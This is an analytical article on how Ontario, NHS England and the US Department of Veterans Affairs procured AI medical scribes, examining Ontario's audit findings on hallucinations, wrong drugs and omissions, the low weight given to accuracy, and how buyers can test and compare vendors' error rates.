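An organization buying an AI system can demand error figures before signing a contract and can run its own tests. AI scribes are a good example of how much of this public buyers do, because Ontario, England and the United States all set terms for buying them in 2025 and 2026 and published at least some of their requirements.

### Twenty vendors and forty notes

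Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, keeps a list of approved AI scribes for doctors and other health professionals. To choose them, it sent every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health then checked the notes the vendors sent back. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government*, reviewed the checkers' comments and found at least one kind of inaccuracy for each of the 20 approved vendors. Some notes included blood tests or a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the published counts.

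| Problem | Vendors affected | Share of vendors | Notes affected, out of 40 | Share of notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 9 | 45% | 9 to 18 | 22.5% to 45% |
| Wrong drug | 12 | 60% | 12 to 24 | 30% to 60% |
| Missing mental health details | 17 | 85% | 23 | 57.5% |

Nine vendors' systems hallucinated, but the auditors don't say how many did so in both notes, so between 9 and 18 notes were affected. If all vendors had the same error rate and the two notes were independent, about 26% of notes would contain a hallucination (1 − √0.55) and 37% a wrong drug. But if the doctor prescribed a drug in only one of the two recordings, only 20 notes could contain a wrong drug, and 12 of them (60%) did.

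Counting the notes with omissions requires no such assumption, because the auditors published two counts. Seventeen vendors missed details in at least one note, and six of those missed details in both. Eleven vendors therefore had one note with omissions and six had two, for a total of 23 notes.

In the auditors' chart, a vendor counts as having omissions only if both of its notes had them, but one faulty note was apparently enough for hallucinations or a wrong drug. The chart shows six vendors with omissions, nine with hallucinations and 12 with a wrong drug. The think tank C.D. Howe Institute (2026) repeated the first two figures as 30% and 45%, which makes omissions look rarer than hallucinations. Counted by note, more notes had omissions than could have had hallucinations.

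#### Why 45% is not a patient's risk

The 45% is the share of vendors that failed on at least one of two recordings, though a patient could easily read it as the chance that a scribe will invent something at the next appointment. The figure depends on the number of recordings. At 26% per note, a test of the same software with one recording would have caught about five of the 20 vendors, and a test with ten would have caught 19. The 45% also gives every vendor equal weight, while patients' risk depends on which scribes their doctors use.

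The news story *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* reports that the AI scribes "regularly generated" false information. The 40 notes are good evidence that errors were common on these two recordings, but two notes per vendor are too few to show whether any one product makes errors regularly.

They can't rank the vendors either. Three vendors missed mental health details in neither of their two notes, 11 in one and six in both. If all 20 had sold the same product, and it missed these details in 57.5% of notes, the expected numbers would be about 4, 10 and 7. The vendors may well differ in quality, but this test was too small to reveal it. Suppose one scribe hallucinates in 20% of its notes and another in 30%. With two notes each, the better scribe would have fewer notes with hallucinations 36% of the time, more 19% of the time and the same number 45% of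 the time.

Vendors also produced the notes on their own premises, without a live demonstration. They had to attest that the notes were unedited, but the auditors point out that vendors could have processed each recording several times. A vendor whose scribe hallucinates in 26% of notes could run it three times and submit the best note, since all three would contain a hallucination less than 2% of the time. Error rates were high, so probably few vendors did this, or they did not notice the errors.

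### Four percent for accuracy

Supply Ontario scored the bidders out of 530 points and approved those with at least 371.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Average of approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls, including bias | 130 | 89 |
| Security | 93 | 55 |
| Acceptance of the standard contract | 53 | 47 |
| Clinical format of the notes | 47 | 43 |
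| Interface, training and pricing | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |
| Total | 530 | 405 |

No criterion had a minimum score at this stage, so a bidder could score zero for accuracy and still pass. The average approved vendor scored 34 points above the pass mark, which is more than the whole accuracy test was worth. Presence in Ontario was worth far more, at 159 of the 530 points, so a vendor that scored zero for it needed full marks on everything else to reach the pass mark of 371.

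The launch of the list gave doctors little indication of this. In Canadian Healthcare Technology (2025), OntarioMD's chief medical officer described criteria that ranged "from documentation accuracy to workflow fit" and were developed with primary care physicians.

The low weight on accuracy and the small test are separate faults. If accuracy had been worth half of all points, luck on two notes would have decided much of the ranking. Testing a thousand notes per vendor would have given Supply Ontario excellent data, but at a weight of 4% the results would hardly have affected the scores.

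The auditors recommended a higher weight for accuracy, security and bias, along with minimum scores. Supply Ontario rejected the higher weight, arguing that the mandatory and scored criteria together were appropriate. But vendors only attested that they met the mandatory requirements, so that stage did not measure accuracy. The agency agreed to minimum scores "to ensure security and privacy controls are emphasized", but did not mention accuracy in that sentence.

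A minimum score is only as reliable as the test used to measure it. If a test checked two notes and required both to be free of hallucinations, an AI scribe that hallucinates in 5% of notes would pass 90% of the time, and one that hallucinates in 26% would still pass 55% of the time.

In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run*, the physicians Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff argue that Supply Ontario's reliance on vendors' own statements about security and privacy, without independent verification, is more worrying than the hallucinations reported in the audit. They are probably right about the approval process as a whole. Verification would also improve the accuracy figures, but only if somebody decided what to count.

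#### "Practitioners will always review the notes"

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, replied that medical practitioners will always review the notes before a decision is made, according to 105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026). With that review, the relevant unit is the signed note rather than the draft. If 26% of drafts contain a hallucination, 2.6% of signed notes will contain one if doctors catch nine in ten of those drafts, and 13% will if they catch half.

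Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow at Oregon Health & Science University, told Federal Practitioner that no current research examines the edited note that goes into the patient's chart. OntarioMD issued guidelines for reviewing notes, but AI scribe software was not required to make doctors confirm that they had reviewed them. Supply Ontario has since agreed to look into whether future contracts can require this. The auditor general, Shelley Spence, noticed that her own doctor was using a scribe and asked the doctor to make sure to check the notes, CP24 (2026) reports.

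Review also catches some errors less reliably than others. Maxim Topaz, who studies AI at Columbia University's nursing school, told Federal Practitioner that omissions are harder to spot than fabrications because the rest of the note still reads coherently. If fewer than 23 notes in Ontario's test had a wrong drug, omissions affected more notes than either of the other two problems. The minister's argument is a good reason to expect fewer errors in charts than in drafts, but a clinic still needs an accuracy test to know how much correcting its doctors will have to do.

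### What other public buyers ask for

The auditors contrasted Ontario with England, where vendors must meet requirements meant to establish accuracy. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells hospitals and clinics to clarify how much evidence a supplier has, including clinicians' findings on the "rate of errors, omissions and other dysfunctions". It specifies no unit for that rate and no maximum acceptable level. Each organization must define its own accuracy measures. The guidance does give an example figure for uptime, 99.9%, which readers can convert to about nine hours of downtime a year.

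NHS England also keeps a list of scribe suppliers, described in its *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2026). Applicants submit demonstration videos of up to three minutes each and a document that covers "model accuracy and control", among other subjects. Officials check that the submission is complete and pass the evidence on to buyers, but they do not endorse the products.

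Buyers may be unable to compare the figures in such evidence. The *Ambient voice technology self certified supplier registry*, as edited in October 2026, lists Tortus and Augnito, whose staff published two of the studies of medical notes described earlier. Tortus's hallucination rate of 1.47% is a share of sentences, while Augnito's 9.1% is a share of claims. The studies also used different definitions and source material, so the sixfold gap is almost no evidence about which product is more accurate.

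NHS England is more precise about benefits. Its *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* reports 23.5% more time in direct interaction with patients and 13.4% more emergency patients seen per shift. NHS England directs NHS organizations to deploy scribes "at pace", but its guidance on evaluation and monitoring is due during 2026 and 2027, and local buyers have had to manage without it. Health Innovation Network South London's *Procuring Emerging Technologies in the NHS* (2026) describes how four London hospital trusts chose a scribe together when evidence was limited and standards were inconsistent. It covers their meetings, business case and specification in some detail, but does not mention any measure of accuracy.

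The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a large public health system and has done more testing than most buyers. Its researchers ran the test described earlier, which compared 11 AI scribes with human note-takers on five simulated visits. Eighteen clinicians wrote the human notes, and 30 raters scored all the notes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them, according to UW Medicine. The unit was a quality score out of 50 for each note. On a visit for back pain, the human notes averaged 43.8 points and the AI notes 20.3. A clinic can't work out from these scores how many corrections to expect.

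The researchers also wrote that "contractual limitations" kept them from interpreting the results for specific vendors, so other hospitals can't use the results to choose a product. The test was part of a competition, apparently the one after which, FedScoop reported, the VA planned to award pilot contracts to the winners, Abridge and Nuance, without further bidding.

The VA's later tender sets numerical limits for drafting time and phone support. *Ambient Scribe Enterprise IDIQ* (2025), a request for information, sets a two-minute limit for producing a draft. The summary of *VA Solicitation for Enterprise Ambient Scribe AI SaaS Solutions* (2026) adds that support staff must answer calls in under a minute and that fewer than 5% of callers may give up waiting. For the AI itself, the summary lists monitoring reports and corrective action plans but no error rate, although the detailed work statement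 may set one.

| Buyer | Accuracy evidence | Unit of the accuracy figure | A target or example with a clear unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply Ontario | Two notes per vendor | Points out of 20 | None for accuracy |
| NHS England | Suppliers' own evidence | Not specified | 99.9% uptime |
| VA | Five simulated visits, then monitoring | Points out of 50 per note | Fewer than 5% of calls abandoned |

Other descriptions of public programs give even less detail about accuracy. Canada Health Infoway's *AI Scribe Program* lists privacy, cybersecurity, integration with medical records and clinical usability among its selection criteria, but not accuracy. The VA's *Transforming care through conversation* reports a 17% increase in the amount of documentation, "with improved accuracy and completeness", but gives no figures for those improvements.

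Uptime and call times are easier to specify than error rates because computers record them automatically. To find errors in a note, somebody has to compare it with the recording and decide what counts as an error. This probably explains much of the difference, but it is a poor reason to leave the unit of counting undefined.

### From a vendor's claim to a clinic's working day

Suppose a vendor claims that 99% of the sentences in its notes are correct. A clinic has five doctors who each see 20 patients a day, and a note averages 25 sentences. The clinic will produce 100 notes a day with 2,500 sentences, 25 of them wrong. The number of notes that need correcting depends on how those errors are distributed among the notes.

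| How errors fall | Notes needing correction per day |
|---|---|
| Never two in one note | 25 |
| Independently | 22 |
| With a correlation of 0.1 within notes | 12 |
| Filling whole notes | 1 |

The doctors have to read all 2,500 sentences to find the 25 wrong ones. If they catch 80%, five wrong sentences a day will enter the records, or about 1,250 in a year of 250 working days. If a fifth of those are serious, one serious error will enter the records each day. The vendor's claim doesn't cover omissions, which would add to these totals.

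#### How many notes to test

The clinic wants to check the 1% error rate to within half a percentage point. With a correlation of 0.1 within notes, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, and the required number of sentences is:

1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 × 3.4 ÷ 0.005² ≈ 5,170

That is about 207 notes. If the clinic ignored the design effect, it would calculate that it needed 61 notes and would think its result was nearly twice as precise as it was. If the true error rate were 2%, a clinic testing 207 notes would correctly reject the vendor's claim about 95% of the time. If the claim were true, the risk of rejecting it would be 5%.

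Different questions need different numbers of notes.

| Question | Notes needed |
|---|---|
| Is the sentence error rate 1%, give or take half a point? | 207 |
| Do fewer than 1% of notes name a wrong drug? | 299, with no such error |
| Which of two scribes has fewer faulty notes, if the true shares are 20% and 30%? | About 290 from each |

The second row uses the exact form of the rule of three. If the clinic finds one wrong drug, it needs about 470 notes with only that error to reach the same conclusion. The third row assumes that the clinic accepts a 20% risk of missing the difference between the scribes. The clinic could use fewer notes if both scribes worked from the same recordings, since a difficult recording would then affect both.

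The recordings also have to resemble the clinic's own visits. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* found that small talk, additional speakers and complex conditions affected the quality of the notes. In the VA's test, the gap between AI and human notes was wider when there was background noise or the speaker wore a mask. Two hundred quiet conversations between one doctor and one patient would give a precise result, but it might not apply to a clinic whose visits are noisier or involve more people.

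### What to ask a vendor for

A vendor who has checked 200 notes can report the results in every useful unit at almost no extra cost. The expensive part is finding the errors, and after that the units are only different ways of adding them up. An invented report might look like this:

| Measure | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sentences | 50 of 5,000 | 1.0% | 0.5% to 1.5% |
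| Notes with a wrong sentence | 24 of 200 | 12% | 8% to 17% |
| Notes with a serious error | 8 of 200 | 4% | 2% to 8% |
| Important facts left out | 300 of 3,000 | 10% | Depends on clustering |
| Recordings without a usable note | 4 of 204 | 2% | 1% to 5% |

The interval for sentences uses the design effect from the clinic's example. With real data, the vendor should estimate the clustering from the notes, as Miller recommends for AI tests in general. If a few doctors supplied most of the recordings, the intervals for notes would also need to be adjusted for clustering by doctor.

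A buyer can use the raw counts to calculate measures that the vendor left out. For example, 176 of the 204 recordings (86%) produced a note with no wrong sentences. This measure counts a missing note as a failure because the doctor then has to write one. A rate per note would leave out the four recordings that produced no note, much as a rate per attempted question leaves out the questions a chatbot declines to answer. The buyer can also calculate the average length of a note, 25 sentences, which is needed to compare this scribe with one whose notes average 15.

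A file with one row per recording would be even better. Each row would list the number of sentences, errors, serious errors and missing facts, with a code for the doctor. The file would contain no medical details, and buyers could use it to measure the clustering themselves. It must include the definition of an error, because a stricter definition alone nearly quadrupled the rate in the Augnito study.

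Researchers already have checklists for reporting this kind of study, such as *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*. But a vendor answering a tender has little reason to follow one unless the buyer requires it in the contract.

#### One unit for the score

No single unit suits every decision. A manager planning the doctors' workload needs the number of wrong sentences per day. Someone deciding whether a letter can go to a patient without being checked first needs the share of letters with a serious error, and a patient with a chronic illness might want to know the chance of a serious error in a year's worth of notes. Developers can publish more than one unit without much trouble, as OpenAI did for GPT-5 with one error rate per claim and another per response.

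A tender has to produce one ranking, and a vendor with five error rates can advertise the most flattering one. The buyer should therefore choose the main measure before seeing any results and keep the others for information. For AI scribes, a good choice would be the number of serious errors per consultation, including omissions. All vendors receive the same consultations, so padding a note doesn't change the denominator, and leaving out important facts adds to the count. The measure is imperfect because clinicians disagree about which errors are serious, so at least two should judge each note.

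#### Who should pay for the test

Checking a note against its recording might take 15 minutes, so checking 200 notes would take 50 hours and cost $7,500 at $150 an hour. The VA's contract has a ceiling of $775.72 million and covers up to 4.7 million monthly licenses, which works out to about $165 per user per month. At that price, the five-doctor clinic would pay $9,900 a year for its scribes, so testing one product would cost about three-quarters as much as using it for a year.

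Testing would cost a large buyer little relative to its budget. Testing 200 notes from each of 11 vendors would take 550 hours and cost about $82,500, or roughly 0.01% of the VA's ceiling. Supply Ontario could have tested its 20 approved vendors for $150,000. Recordings and a second judge would add to the cost, but even at several times the price, testing would be a small part of the cost of a provincial program.

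Time can limit testing more than money does. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared only 18 pairs of notes because the data had to be collected before the trial began. Language models can speed up the checking, but Fox and colleagues found that the models' verdicts depend heavily on their instructions. A buyer who uses a model should have clinicians check a random sample of its verdicts, including some on notes it passed.

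Provinces and national health services should run the tests and publish the results by vendor, so that small clinics don't have to. They would need to secure the right to publish before testing, a right the VA's researchers evidently lacked. They would also have to repeat the tests. Participants in the C.D. Howe Institute's discussion pointed out that Ontario's findings apply to the tools in use up to the summer of 2025, and vendors have probably changed their software many times since.
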